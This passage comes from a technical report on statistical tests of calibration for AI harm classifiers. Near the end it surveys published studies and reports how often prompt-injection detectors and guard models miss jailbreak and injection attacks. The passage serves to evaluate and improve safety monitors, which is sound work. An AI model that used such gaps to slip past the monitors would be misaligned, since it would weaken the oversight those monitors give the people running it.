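Rare events are also a problem. Connelly and Lalonde calculate that a sample of 10,000 would need 802 groups if it contained 4,000 events but 250 if it contained 500. If 1% of 10,000 texts were harmful, the formula would give 50 groups with an average of two harmful texts each, which is too few for the chi-squared approximation.

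By design, the formula also cancels the sensitivity that a larger sample would add. A test with 4,000 labeled texts and 130 groups is about as sensitive as one with 1,000 texts and ten groups.

Lemeshow has also begun to run the test with many numbers of groups to see whether the result holds. He gives the example of an intensive-care model tested on 4,212 new patients with 15 numbers of groups, from 10 to 150. The p-values ranged from 0.02 to 0.79, and only the test with 50 groups rejected the model. One rejection in 15 is not surprising for a calibrated model, but there is no agreed number of rejections that counts as failure.

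#### Subsampling

Another approach is to run the test on many small samples from the full data set. For data sets of at least 100,000 cases, Lemeshow reports a recommendation to draw 100 subsets of 5,000 cases and conclude that the model fits poorly if the test rejects it in more than ten of them. The researchers chose this rule from simulations, in which the test missed poorly fitting models when the subsets were smaller, and the rule rejected correct models too often when the full data set had fewer than 100,000 cases.

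This rule implies a tolerance for miscalibration but doesn't state it. For the test to reject in more than about ten of 100 subsets, its power in each must be above 10%, which requires a $\lambda$ of about 1.5 on held-out data with ten groups. With 5,000 texts per subset, a guard with an ECE above about 0.009 will usually fail. An operator might consider that limit too strict or too lenient.

Connelly and Lalonde subsampled 1,118,829 customer records and refitted a model of repeat purchases to each sample. The test rejected the model in 6% of 1,000 samples of 1,000 customers each. With samples of 25,000 and thousands of groups, the median p-value was 0.25. A correct model would have a median near 0.5, though they consider both sets of p-values close to what a correct model would produce. Either the larger samples exposed a real misfit or the groups were too small for the chi-squared approximation.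 They did not settle on a rule for turning the p-values into a decision.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory found in simulations that a resampling version of the HL test rejected correct models far too often. But their data sets had at most 5,000 cases, and the method is meant for much larger ones.

#### An explicit tolerance

Nattino, Pennell and Lemeshow (2020), in *Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models in large samples*, change the null hypothesis instead of the sample. They define

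$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{n}},$$

which measures miscalibration independently of sample size, and test whether $\varepsilon$ is above a chosen limit $\varepsilon_0$. The HL statistic stays the same, but the analyst compares it with a noncentral chi-squared distribution whose noncentrality is $n\varepsilon_0^2$. The documentation for their software, *Modified Hosmer-Lemeshow Test for Large Samples*, includes an example with 500,000 simulated cases and a model that leaves out a negligible interaction. The ordinary test rejects this model, but the modified one does not. The software also gives a confidence interval for $\varepsilon$.

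By default, $\varepsilon_0$ is the value expected of a model with a p-value of exactly 0.05 in a sample of one million. For held-out data and ten groups, that is

$$\varepsilon_0 = \sqrt{\frac{18.31 - 10}{10^6}} \approx 0.0029.$$

The earlier inequality implies that $\varepsilon$ is at least twice the ECE, so a guard within this limit has an ECE of at most 0.0014. The default is therefore very strict for a harm classifier. In the worked example, the estimate of $\varepsilon$ is $\sqrt{24.5/1000}$, or about 0.16.

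An operator can choose a more practical limit, such as an $\varepsilon_0$ of 0.04, which tolerates errors of two percentage points at scores near 0.5. With 10,000 texts, the noncentrality is then 16, and the threshold rises from 18.31 to about 42.5. The same limit allows much smaller errors near 0 and 1. At a score of 0.001, the allowed error is about 0.13 percentage points, which would still more than double the risk.

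Liu and Fernández (2020), in *Discussion on "Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models"*, extended the method to outcomes with three to five ordered categories. In their simulations of models with a small error, the ordinary test rejected 52% to 72% of the time at the 5% level with samples of a million, but the modified test never rejected at any sample size up to a million. They conclude that the modified test seems to be more conservative for ordered categories.

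A mistake in the formula is a more likely explanation. Liu and Fernández print the noncentrality as $n\varepsilon_0$, but Nattino's software uses $n\varepsilon_0^2$. With a million cases and three categories, the printed formula gives a noncentrality of about 3,250 instead of 10.6, which makes the threshold so high that the test would almost never reject. In samples of 25,000, the squared formula gives the modified test nearly the same threshold as the ordinary test, so the two should have rejected at nearly the same rate. Instead, the ordinary test rejected about 3% to 4% of the time and the modified test 0%. The simulations are therefore weak evidence against the method itself.

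#### Confidence bands

The remaining approach estimates the whole calibration curve, the true rate of events at each score, and puts a confidence band around it. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, assume only that the true rate never falls as the score rises. If 30 of 100 texts with scores between 0.2 and 0.3 are harmful, the curve is unlikely to be far above 30% at scores of 0.2 or below, or far below 30% at scores of 0.3 or above. Their method calculates exact binomial limits like these for every range of scores and keeps the tightest ones. The limits are set wide enough that the band contains the whole curve at least 95% of the time, whatever the sample size.

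They tested three models of low birth weight on a million births that weren't used to fit the models. The HL test gave p-values of practically zero for all three, but only the first model's band contained the diagonal, where predicted and true rates are equal, at every score. Among babies whose risk the first model put at 5%, the true rate was between 4.6% and 6.7%.

The HL test's rejection of the first model may be correct, even though Dimitriadis and colleagues call that model well calibrated. Their bands are wider than they need to be, so they can miss small errors. In their simulations, the bands contained the true curve over 99.8% of the time whenever the assumption held, although the target was 95%. A true rate of 6.7% would also be about a third higher than the predicted 5%, which might matter to an operator whose cut-off is near 5%.

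The assumption that the curve never falls can also be wrong. For the second model, the upper and lower limits crossed at predictions between 0.1% and 2.7%, which showed that the true rate fell somewhere as the predicted risk rose.

Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend at least 5,000 observations, because the bands are too wide to be useful in smaller samples. Unlike the ordinary HL test, the bands can support the conclusion that a guard's error is within some tolerance, say three percentage points. An operator takes as the null hypothesis that the error exceeds three points, and rejects it if the whole band lies within three points of the diagonal. This reversed test is harder to pass with a small sample, and becomes easier as the sample grows if the guard has only trivial errors.

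## Which tests find what Hosmer-Lemeshow misses

Labelling more texts gives the Hosmer-Lemeshow (HL) test more power, but only against errors that remain after grouping. If a classifier's scores are too high for some texts in a group and too low for others, the errors cancel, and a larger sample doesn't help.

### Errors that cancel

In a more extreme version of the earlier two-language example, a guard gives 100 English texts and 100 Bengali texts a score of 0.3 each. The true probability of harm is 0.1 for the English texts and 0.5 for the Bengali texts. On average, 10 + 50 = 60 of the texts are harmful, which matches the 200 × 0.3 = 60 implied by the scores.

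If every sample has 100 texts in each language, the HL test is even less likely to reject this guard than a calibrated one. The number of harmful texts has a variance of 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 34, but the HL formula uses 200 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42. The group therefore adds 34/42 = 0.81 to the statistic on average, compared with 1 for a calibrated guard.

Grouping the same texts by language reveals the miscalibration. The gaps are then about −20 and +20, each with a variance of 21 if the guard's scores are correct. The statistic is about 38, far above the threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom.

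The guard is still calibrated at this score. But an operator with a cut-off of 0.2 would block all the English texts at this score, although their true risk is below the cut-off, and an operator with a cut-off of 0.4 would pass all the Bengali texts, although their true risk is above it. The calibration also depends on the mix of languages. If the share of Bengali texts at this score grows from half to three quarters, 40% of all texts at this score will be harmful, and the guard will be miscalibrated even though its weights haven't changed.

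Narrower score groups can reveal errors that cancel out between different scores, but they can't separate the English and Bengali texts, which have identical scores. Separating those requires information about the texts themselves.

### Searching for the worst grouping

An analyst who suspects that a guard is miscalibrated in some languages can test each language separately. But with 20 languages and a 5% threshold for each test, a guard that is calibrated in every language would fail at least one test 64% of the time. The analyst may also not know which feature of the texts affects calibration.

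Zhang, Ding and Yang (2019), in *Is a Classification Procedure Good Enough?*, introduced a test called BAGofT that searches for a revealing grouping in one part of the data and tests it on the rest:

1. Split the data into a search part and a test part, and fit the classifier to the search part.
2. Divide each residual in the search part by its standard deviation, $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$. Train a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict these residuals from the inputs.
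3. Sort the cases by predicted residual and cut the list into groups. Try several numbers of groups and keep the one at which adding the last group raised the statistic most.
4. Use the forest to assign the test cases to the same groups, and calculate

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in k} (y_i - p_i)\right)^2}{\sum_{i \in k} p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

The analyst compares $T$ with a chi-squared distribution with $K$ degrees of freedom. The generalised HL test uses the same formula on held-out data, but with different groups. The labels in the test part didn't influence the groups, so the analyst doesn't have to correct for the number of groupings tried.

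In the language example, a forest given each text's language would separate the English texts from the Bengali ones. If half of the 200 texts were held out for testing, gaps of 10 in each direction would give $T = 19.0$ and a p-value of about 0.00007.

The two parts need not be equal. For parametric models such as logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues recommend a test part of $5\sqrt{n}$ cases, or about 141 out of 800. A single random split can give an unlucky result, so they repeat the procedure on several splits and average the p-values. They then simulate labels from the fitted model to see how small the average would be by chance. Usually, 10 to 20 splits were enough for a stable answer.

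They compared BAGofT with the residual-prediction test of Janková and colleagues on lasso logistic regressions with 800 cases and 500 inputs. The true model contained a term that the regression left out. These are the rejection rates over 100 data sets:

| Omitted term | Coefficient | BAGofT | Residual-prediction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% | 0% |
| Interaction | 1 | 52% | 4% |
| Interaction | 2 | 100% | 79% |
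| Square | 0.5 | 32% | 0% |
| Square | 1 | 96% | 61% |

BAGofT got these results after narrowing the 500 inputs to the five most closely related to the residuals. In a similar simulation with an interaction coefficient of 1, power was 61% with this step and 8% without it. In smaller simulations with two or three inputs, BAGofT also rejected wrong models more often than the HL test in every setting.

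Zhang and colleagues predicted Alzheimer's diagnoses for 1,309 people from seven summary measures of their micro-RNA, small molecules that regulate genes. The HL test did not reject the model (p = 0.42), but BAGofT did (p = 0.00). The forest pointed to a ninth measure that the model had left out, and after they added it, BAGofT no longer rejected the model.

The HL test's result may be correct here, because BAGofT, like the residual-based tests described earlier, can reject a calibrated model. A BAGofT rejection means that the guard's scores are wrong for some identifiable set of texts, even if the errors cancel overall.

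### Using BAGofT on a neural network

Zhang and colleagues also applied BAGofT to neural networks, including two that diagnosed COVID-19 from 628 lung scans. When trained on 90% of the scans, a network with one hidden neuron was right 71% of the time and a network with seven was right 72%. BAGofT rejected the smaller network (p = 0.03) but not the larger one (p = 0.62). In another experiment, BAGofT rejected a one-neuron network that had learned to distinguish trousers from blouses. The pixels that best predicted the network's errors were in the gap between the trouser legs.

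These experiments tested a method of training a network rather than a single finished network, because BAGofT fits a new classifier each time it splits the data. Zhang and colleagues trained on 90%, 75% and 50% of the data. If BAGofT rejects only at 50%, they conclude that the training method works but needs enough data. If it rejects at all three, the training method has missed something important. Not rejecting at 90% is weaker evidence that the training method works, since only 10% of the data is left for the test.

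BAGofT has difficulty with overfitted classifiers. If a network has memorised the data that BAGofT's random forest searches for miscalibration, it has almost no residuals there, and the forest finds no pattern. An analyst testing a guard whose weights are fixed can avoid this by skipping the fitting step and splitting held-out texts into a search part and a test part. The residuals in the search part are then errors on texts the guard was not trained on. The forest also needs inputs that could explain these errors, such as language, length, topic or the guard's internal activations.

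The theory behind the test requires both the true and the predicted probabilities to be at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. Otherwise a single surprising label can dominate a group, as with the harmless text scored 0.9999 in the previous section. Many guard scores don't meet this requirement. Some of Zhang and colleagues' simulations didn't either, and the test still worked, but their probabilities were probably less extreme than a guard's. Simulating the p-value from the guard's scores is safer than relying on the chi-squared distribution.

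### Trying many widths of group

Ten groups are too few to detect a guard whose scores are alternately too high and too low over short stretches of the scale. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *T-Cal*, address this with a test that uses many numbers of groups, doubling from 2 to 4 to 8 and so on. For a guard with two labels, the statistic is

$$T = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\left[(\bar y_m - \bar s_m)^2 - \frac{1}{n_m^2}\sum_{i \in m}(y_i - s_i)^2\right].$$

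The first term in the brackets is the squared gap between the observed rate and the mean score in group $m$. The second term removes the part of that squared gap expected from chance, so $T$ averages zero for a calibrated guard. T-Cal rejects calibration if $T$ is too large for at least one of the numbers of groups it tries. Each threshold is stricter than it would be for a single test, which keeps the overall type I error rate at 5%.

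The error that T-Cal can reliably detect depends on how smoothly the true rate of harm varies with the score. With two labels, the smallest detectable error shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-2s/(4s+1)},$$

apart from a small extra cost for not knowing the smoothness $s$ in advance. If $s = 1$, the gap between the true rate and the score can't change faster than some fixed multiple of the change in the score. Detecting an error half as large then takes 5.7 times as many texts. It takes eight times as many if $s = 0.5$, which allows sharper changes, and close to four times as many if the curve is very smooth. Lee and colleagues prove that no test can beat this rate for all curves of a given smoothness.

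Miscalibration is harder to detect when a guard chooses among more categories. With ten categories and $s = 1$, an analyst who tests all ten probabilities together needs about 90 times as many texts to halve the detectable error.

An operator can't use the rate to calculate how many texts are needed, because it leaves out an unknown constant. The rate also assumes that scores are spread fairly evenly over the scale, which is rarely true of guard scores in ordinary traffic. Unlike the HL statistic, $T$ doesn't divide by the variance, so understating a risk of 0.002 as 0.001 adds only about 0.000001 to $T$. This makes T-Cal a poor choice for checking very low scores.

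#### Results on image networks

Lee and colleagues tested nine networks on three standard sets of labelled images. They used the looser definition of calibration common to most work on guard models, which concerns a network's confidence in its chosen label. All nine networks failed before recalibration. They then recalibrated each network in five ways and tested it on 8,000 or 40,000 new images. The recalibrated networks still failed in 33 of the 45 cases.

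T-Cal's results did not always match the ECE ranking. On one set of 8,000 images, T-Cal rejected a network with an ECE of 0.62% but not another with an ECE of 1.13%. Both had gone through isotonic regression. These ECE values were calculated with 15 equal-width groups, so they are subject to the cancellation and noise described earlier.

The number of rejections may be a little too high. Lee and colleagues describe setting the threshold for each number of groups so that 5% of simulated values exceed it. If they did not divide the 5% among the numbers of groups, the whole test would reject calibrated networks more than 5% of the time.

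In a simulation with 10,000 cases and a rapidly oscillating error, T-Cal missed far fewer miscalibrated models than a test based on ECE with a fixed number of groups. The comparison favoured T-Cal because the researchers designed the error to be hard to detect with wide groups and used its known smoothness to choose the best number of groups for T-Cal.

#### What no test can detect

T-Cal needs the true rate of harm to vary somewhat smoothly with the score, because detecting miscalibration is impossible otherwise. Lee and colleagues prove that if the rate need only be a continuous function of the score, then at every sample size, a test that rejects calibrated guards 5% of the time will reject some guard with an ECE of at least 0.1 no more than 5% of the time.

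The proof uses errors that are narrower than the spacing between the scores. Suppose the scale is divided into a billion bands, and a separate coin toss for each band decides whether the true rate there is 0.1 above the score or 0.1 below it. (Scores near 0 and 1 need smaller errors.) If 1,000 texts have scores spread evenly over the scale, the chance that any two share a band is about 1 in 2,000. If no two share a band, each text's true rate is equally likely to be above or below its score, so the labels have exactly the same distribution as those of a calibrated guard. Smoothing the jumps between bands makes the curve of true rates continuous without changing the argument.

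The guard in the proof is constructed for a particular sample size. With enough additional texts, several would fall in each band, and that guard's errors would become detectable. Still, a passed test is evidence of calibration only if one assumes that the curve isn't too jagged.

That assumption seems reasonable for a neural network's raw scores, because similar scores usually come from similar internal calculations. Lee and colleagues give a rough argument for it but say they can't verify it on real data. The assumption is less reasonable for models such as decision trees, whose predictions jump from one value to another. It isn't needed when scores are rounded to a few distinct values, because the analyst can test each value separately.

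T-Cal uses only scores and labels, so it can't detect the error in the language example, no matter how narrow the groups are.

### Checking a guard repeatedly

Operators may want to check a guard every week, but repeated testing produces false alarms. If an analyst runs the ordinary HL test on ten separate weekly batches, a calibrated guard has a 40% chance of failing at least once. Over a year of weekly tests, the chance rises to 93%.

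The e-value test of Henzi and colleagues offers a way around this. It works like a series of bets against the guard. The analyst starts with a stake of 1 and, before seeing each label, chooses a probability of harm $q$ to bet on. If the guard's score is $p$, the stake is multiplied by $q/p$ when the text turns out to be harmful and by $(1-q)/(1-p)$ when it doesn't. If the guard is calibrated, the average multiplier is

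$$p \cdot \frac{q}{p} + (1-p) \cdot \frac{1-q}{1-p} = 1,$$

so no betting strategy makes money on average. The current stake is the e-value. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5% for a calibrated guard, however often the analyst looks. An operator can therefore check the e-value after every label and stop as soon as it reaches 20. The analyst can also multiply e-values from successive batches. Values of 5 and 6 are weak evidence separately, but together they give 30.

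Suppose the guard scores a stream of texts 0.3 and half of them are harmful. An analyst who bets on 0.5 multiplies the stake by 1.67 for each harmful text and by 0.71 for each harmless one. The stake grows by about 9% per text and typically reaches 20 times its starting value after about 34 texts. A real analyst doesn't know the true rate and has to estimate $q$ from earlier texts, which slows the growth.

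Henzi and colleagues estimate $q$ by isotonic regression. They prove that an ideal version of their test will detect essentially any miscalibration once the sample is large enough. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because they hold the guard fixed while the sample grows. But the ideal version averages over every possible order of the texts, which is feasible only for a handful of texts.

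The version they tested works on a fixed sample. It estimates $q$ on one half of the data, bets on the other half, and averages the results over many random splits. It doesn't allow continuous checking, and they leave the power of a sequential isotonic test to future work.

The practical version is very conservative. In simulations with 1,024 to 8,192 cases, it rejected calibrated predictions at most 1% of the time and had less power than the HL test against miscalibrated ones. Splitting the data reduces power somewhat, but most of the loss came from having to estimate $q$. With the true probabilities, the test's power was close to that of the HL test.

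The e-value test gave steadier answers than the HL test on the Taiwanese credit-card data. The e-value was about $7 \times 10^{28}$ for the original regression, 20.04 after isotonic recalibration and 6.14 after averaging 100 of these recalibrations. But the test's result still depends on the random splits. Repeating the calculation for the isotonic predictions with different random numbers gave e-values from about 16 to 27, so the test would reject in some runs and not in others.

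### Simpler tests for common errors

Many guards are simply overconfident, and a test designed for that error needs less data than one that looks for everything. A common approach is to fit the Platt scaling regression to held-out texts and check whether it changes the scores:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)} = \alpha + \beta\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

A calibrated guard has an intercept $\alpha$ of 0 and a slope $\beta$ of 1. The overconfident guard from the first section, whose log-odds were three times too large, has a slope of 1/3. If the slope is 1, a positive intercept means the scores are too low. Testing both values at once uses two degrees of freedom, so 80% power requires a noncentrality of 9.6, compared with 16.2 for the HL test with ten groups. The analyst therefore needs roughly 40% fewer texts. This joint test can miss a calibration curve that bends away from the diagonal and back.

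The GiViTI belt, developed by an Italian intensive-care research group, allows for bends in the calibration curve. It adds the square, cube and higher powers of the log-odds when the data support them, and tests whether the resulting curve differs from the diagonal. A confidence band around the curve shows where on the scale the scores are wrong.

Spiegelhalter's test needs neither groups nor a fitted curve. It adds up the residuals after multiplying each by $1 - 2s_i$:

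$$z = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - s_i)(1 - 2s_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (1-2s_i)^2\,s_i(1-s_i)}}.$$

If the guard is calibrated, $z$ roughly follows a standard normal distribution. The weights are positive for scores below 0.5 and negative for scores above it, so $z$ increases when there is more harm than predicted at low scores or less harm than predicted at high scores. In the earlier example with 1,000 texts, where the guard was overconfident, $z$ is 4.75. The p-value is about 2 in a million, compared with 1.5 in 10,000 for the HL test.

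The same weights can make $z$ miss a guard whose scores are too low everywhere. Suppose a guard scores 100 texts at 0.2, of which 28 are harmful, and another 100 at 0.8, of which 88 are harmful. Each group has eight more harmful texts than expected, but the weighted residuals cancel, so $z$ is 0. The HL statistic with these two groups is 8, with a p-value of 0.018.

None of these three tests can detect the error in the language example either.

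### A benchmark of more than twenty tests

In July 2026, Ebrahim and El-Kotory published the largest comparison of such tests so far. They simulated logistic regressions with 200 to 5,000 cases and ran more than 20 tests on 10,000 data sets for each scenario, enough that differences of more than about one percentage point are unlikely to be chance. They measured type I error using correct models with five different input distributions, and power using models that left out a squared term or an interaction, with a mild and a severe version of each.

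The Hosmer-Lemeshow test rejected correct models about 5% of the time, as it should, but its power to detect wrong models was mediocre, especially when the errors were mild. Ebrahim and El-Kotory recommend five tests instead. One is the GiViTI belt. Two others, McCullagh's test and the Osius-Rojek test, compute Pearson's chi-squared statistic from individual cases and correct its mean and variance. The fourth, the le Cessie-van Houwelingen test, averages residuals over cases with similar inputs and checks whether the averages differ from zero. The fifth, the Stute-Zhu test, adds up the residuals in order of predicted risk and checks whether the running total strays too far from zero.

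McCullagh's test did best overall. With only 200 cases, it detected the severe interaction more than 70% of the time. In that scenario, a yes-or-no input raised the true probability from 0.2 to 0.9 at one end of another input's range and made no difference at the other end.

These rankings apply to unpenalized, low-dimensional logistic regressions tested on the data used to fit them. The benchmark did not include neural networks or other black-box models, and it did not evaluate the T-Cal test.

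Some of their advice would be wrong for a frozen guard. They warn against Spiegelhalter's test, which almost never rejected anything, and they found that a test of the slope and intercept had no power. But the benchmark ran these tests on the data used to fit the models, and maximum likelihood had already removed the errors that the tests detect best. Held-out data still contain those errors, as the value of 4.75 in the worked example shows.

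The advantage of McCullagh's test may not hold for safety classifiers either. Pearson's statistic sums $(y-s)^2/(s(1-s))$ over individual texts, so one harmless text with a score of 0.9999 adds about 10,000, and a few extreme scores could decide the result.

#### The birth-weight model

Ebrahim and El-Kotory also ran other tests on the birth-weight model with two missing interactions, which the HL test had not rejected. None of the recommended five rejected it either:

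| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| McCullagh | 0.94 |
| Spiegelhalter | 0.87 |
| le Cessie-van Houwelingen | 0.72 |
| GiViTI belt | 0.59 |
| Osius-Rojek | 0.36 |
| Hosmer-Lemeshow | 0.26 |
| Stute-Zhu | 0.12 |
| Hybrid grouping test | 0.07 |
| Deviance, grouped | 0.03 |
| Farrington, grouped | 0.01 |

Both tests that rejected the model work by grouping mothers with identical inputs. Only 17 combinations of inputs occur more than once among the 188 births, so these tests' p-values are rough. Even if they were exact, two low p-values out of ten would not be strong evidence against the model. If the model were correct and the tests independent, the smallest of ten p-values would be 0.013 or less about 12% of the time.

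Ebrahim and El-Kotory rely more on a smoothed calibration curve, which wavered above and below the diagonal and moved closer to it when they added the interactions. They conclude that analysts should always plot such a curve. The plot is useful, but 188 births are too few to establish whether the model without the interactions was miscalibrated. An observed rate based on 40 births near a predicted risk of 0.45 has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so a calibrated model could easily produce a similar curve. Adding terms to a model also tends to improve its fit to the same data, whether or not the terms reflect real effects.

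The passing results may be correct, because the errors from the missing interactions may cancel out among mothers with the same predicted risk.

### Matching the test to the suspected fault

The best test depends on what the analyst suspects is wrong. Every row of this table except the last assumes a frozen guard and held-out texts.

| Suspected fault | Suitable test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
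| Scores too high or too low overall | Compare the total number of harmful texts with the sum of the scores | Misses errors that cancel across the scale |
| Overconfidence or underconfidence | Calibration slope and intercept, or Spiegelhalter's test | Can miss a bend in the curve |
| A broad error somewhere on the scale | GiViTI belt or HL test | Misses rapid changes |
| Errors that alternate over short stretches of the scale | T-Cal | Needs a fairly smooth curve and many texts |
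| Errors in a known subset, such as one language | HL test on that subset | Needs enough labels in the subset |
| Errors in an unknown subset | BAGofT, with separate held-out texts for the search and the test | Finds only errors that the chosen inputs can predict |
| Calibration that may change over time | Sequential e-value test | Less power, and needs a good betting rule |
| A regression missing a squared term or interaction, checked on its fitting data | McCullagh or le Cessie-van Houwelingen; the generalised HL test if there are replicates | Doesn't detect overconfidence caused by fitting |

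Running every test and reporting the lowest p-value would raise too many false alarms. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, a calibrated guard would fail at least one about 30% of the time. An analyst who suspects several faults can divide the 5% among the tests before seeing any labels, giving the largest share to the test for the fault that would do the most damage.

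## What calibration checks on harm classifiers have found

Researchers have checked the calibration of guard models mainly with ECE, which *ProbGuard* (2026), a risk estimator, also relies on. None of the larger studies reports an HL test or any other formal test of calibration, but the published figures are often detailed enough to work out what an HL test would have shown.

### Overconfidence on public benchmarks

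In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve public datasets. Six could classify prompts, and all nine could classify responses. They calculated expected calibration error (ECE) by sorting verdicts into 15 equal-width confidence bands. The best average ECE was 0.144 on prompts, from WildGuard, and 0.114 on responses, from MD-Judge. The worst averages were 0.285 on prompts and 0.280 on responses. Several guard models were overconfident, giving most of their verdicts a confidence between 90% and 100%. Results also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's ECE was 0.044 on one set of prompts and 0.338 on another.

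Hu found the same fault in general-purpose models used as moderators. Hu tested six models on Safety-Flag, a dataset of about 1,400 items, with roughly 200 from each of seven benchmarks. About half of the items are harmful. Over the whole dataset, the models' expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.126 to 0.368. The models were small, open-weight and from 2024 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current frontier models. When Hu asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, every model's answers were better calibrated than its token probabilities.

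Hu also tested four dedicated guards. Their ECE averaged about 0.13 on benchmarks that didn't overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. But better calibration didn't mean fewer misses. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, while the general-purpose models missed 18.2% on average. (ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm.)

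Lek and colleagues compared thirteen guards and found that average ECE over seven datasets ranged from 0.088 for their own LLaDA-Guard to 0.258 for a small version of Granite Guardian. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training guards to give paraphrases similar scores also improved their calibration, so training methods aimed at other problems may help too.

### Applying the Hosmer-Lemeshow test to published figures

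Hu's figures use the looser definition of calibration, which requires only that a model's confidence match its accuracy. An analyst can run the HL test on this definition by grouping items by confidence and counting correct verdicts as events. Harm scores that are calibrated in the strict sense also meet the looser definition, so a model that fails this version of the test is miscalibrated under both.

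The bound from the section on sample size, $\lambda \ge 4n\,\text{ECE}^2$, gives the smallest $\lambda$ the test could have had. With ten groups, 80% power requires a $\lambda$ of about 16. The last two columns use the roughly 700 items that Hu held out when fitting each temperature.

| Model | ECE on 1,400 items | $\lambda$ at least | ECE after temperature scaling | $\lambda$ at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
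| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 89 | 0.038 | 4.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 90 | 0.048 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 158 | 0.037 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 213 | 0.051 | 7.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 217 | 0.035 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 758 | 0.118 | 39 |

Before recalibration, the HL test would almost certainly have rejected all six models. The upward bias of estimated ECE, which Hu gives as a reason to pool the benchmarks, has little effect here. A calibrated model with confidences spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 would have an estimated ECE of about 0.026 on 1,400 items in ten equal groups, far below 0.126. The lowest limit of Hu's 95% intervals, calculated by resampling the items, is 0.105, which still gives a $\lambda$ of 62.

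The bias matters a great deal after recalibration. On 700 items, the same calibrated model would show an ECE of about 0.037. Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B had values between 0.035 and 0.038, so their remaining error could be close to zero, or real but too small to detect. At this sample size, the bound guarantees 80% power only if the true ECE is at least 0.076. At a true ECE of 0.035, it guarantees about 18%. Passing an HL test after recalibration would therefore be weak evidence that the recalibration had worked for these three models. Llama-3.1-8B would very probably still fail.

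The upward bias in ECE is larger in small subsets. Hu's figures for the dedicated guards are averages over benchmarks of about 200 items each, and at that size the same calibrated model would show an ECE of about 0.07. Aegis had the lowest ECE of the guards, 0.076, and much of that could be due to chance.

Liu's team used even smaller subsets. They split 540 responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules, into ten sets of 33 to 69 according to which chatbot wrote them. One guard's ECE ranged from 0.030 to 0.301 across the sets, and Liu and colleagues concluded that guards are inconsistent across chatbots. But on 45 responses in 15 bands, a calibrated guard could show an ECE of roughly 0.12 by chance if its confidences were evenly spread. The largest differences are probably real, but many of the smaller ones may not be. An HL test would have accounted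 for the sample size, though with so few responses it would have needed simulated p-values.

### When temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling seems to work well when it is fitted and tested on similar data. Na reduced the ECE of a guard that outputs only a label from 0.043 to 0.015 with a single temperature. Two other studies concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a chatbot will read. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) fitted a temperature to each of two purpose-trained detectors. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, fitted temperatures on a separate set of 2,000 items, then tested detectors on 47,611 items from four benchmarks.

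| Models | Data used to fit the temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two purpose-trained detectors (*PIDS-Bench*) | Validation split | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Six general-purpose models (Hu) | Other half of the same items | 0.13 to 0.37 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M (Lan and colleagues) | Separate set of 2,000 | 0.821 | 0.571 |
| Six guards on ordinary prompts (Liu and colleagues) | XSTest, a set of 450 prompts | 0.211 | 0.205 |
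| The same six guards on jailbreak prompts | XSTest | 0.508 | 0.491 |

Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on one benchmark and used it on all the others, which is closer to an operator's situation when new kinds of text arrive. On average, this made almost no difference to prompt classification. For MD-Judge, the best-calibrated guard on responses, it raised the average ECE from 0.114 to 0.145.

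Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it can't correct a model that is biased towards one verdict. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items, and a high temperature only brought those scores closer to 0.5. Platt scaling, which can also shift the log-odds, might have done better.

Prompt Guard 2 86M shows this limit most clearly. It missed 93.2% of the attacks and gave those an average attack probability of about 1%. Attacks made up 88.2% of the items, so a detector that scored every item 0.5 would have had an ECE of 0.38, lower than Prompt Guard's 0.571 after recalibration. The temperature fitted on 2,000 items therefore worked poorly on the test items.

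Lan and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model whose developer trained it to output calibrated probabilities. Its ECE was 0.541, compared with 0.221 for GPT-5.5, which stated a probability when asked. Over three quarters of the test items came from a single benchmark, and nearly all of those were attacks, so these figures apply mostly to one kind of attack. They also warn that some items may be transformed versions of others. If so, an HL test that treated the items as independent would exaggerate the evidence against calibration, although errors this large would surely remain significant.

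Temperature scaling did not reduce false alarms in *PIDS-Bench* on benign prompts that look like attacks, as expected at a cut-off of 0.5. The detectors' overall ECE was only 0.011 before scaling, which shows that a low overall ECE does not rule out errors on an identifiable group of harmless prompts.

Na found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard model that reasons before its verdict were at zero or one, which leaves almost no intermediate scores to rescale. Grouping such scores for an HL test would be pointless, because an analyst can count the errors among the texts the model scored as certainly harmful and among those it scored as certainly safe.

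### Jailbreaks and unfamiliar formats

Calibration was much worse on jailbreak prompts. The six guards that Liu and colleagues tested on them had an average ECE of 0.51. (Their printed average of 0.540 leaves out WildGuard, which had the lowest value.) The nine guards that judged the chatbots' responses to these prompts were better calibrated, averaging 0.20. Jailbreak prompts often look nothing like ordinary requests, while a harmful response may look much the same however the user obtained it.

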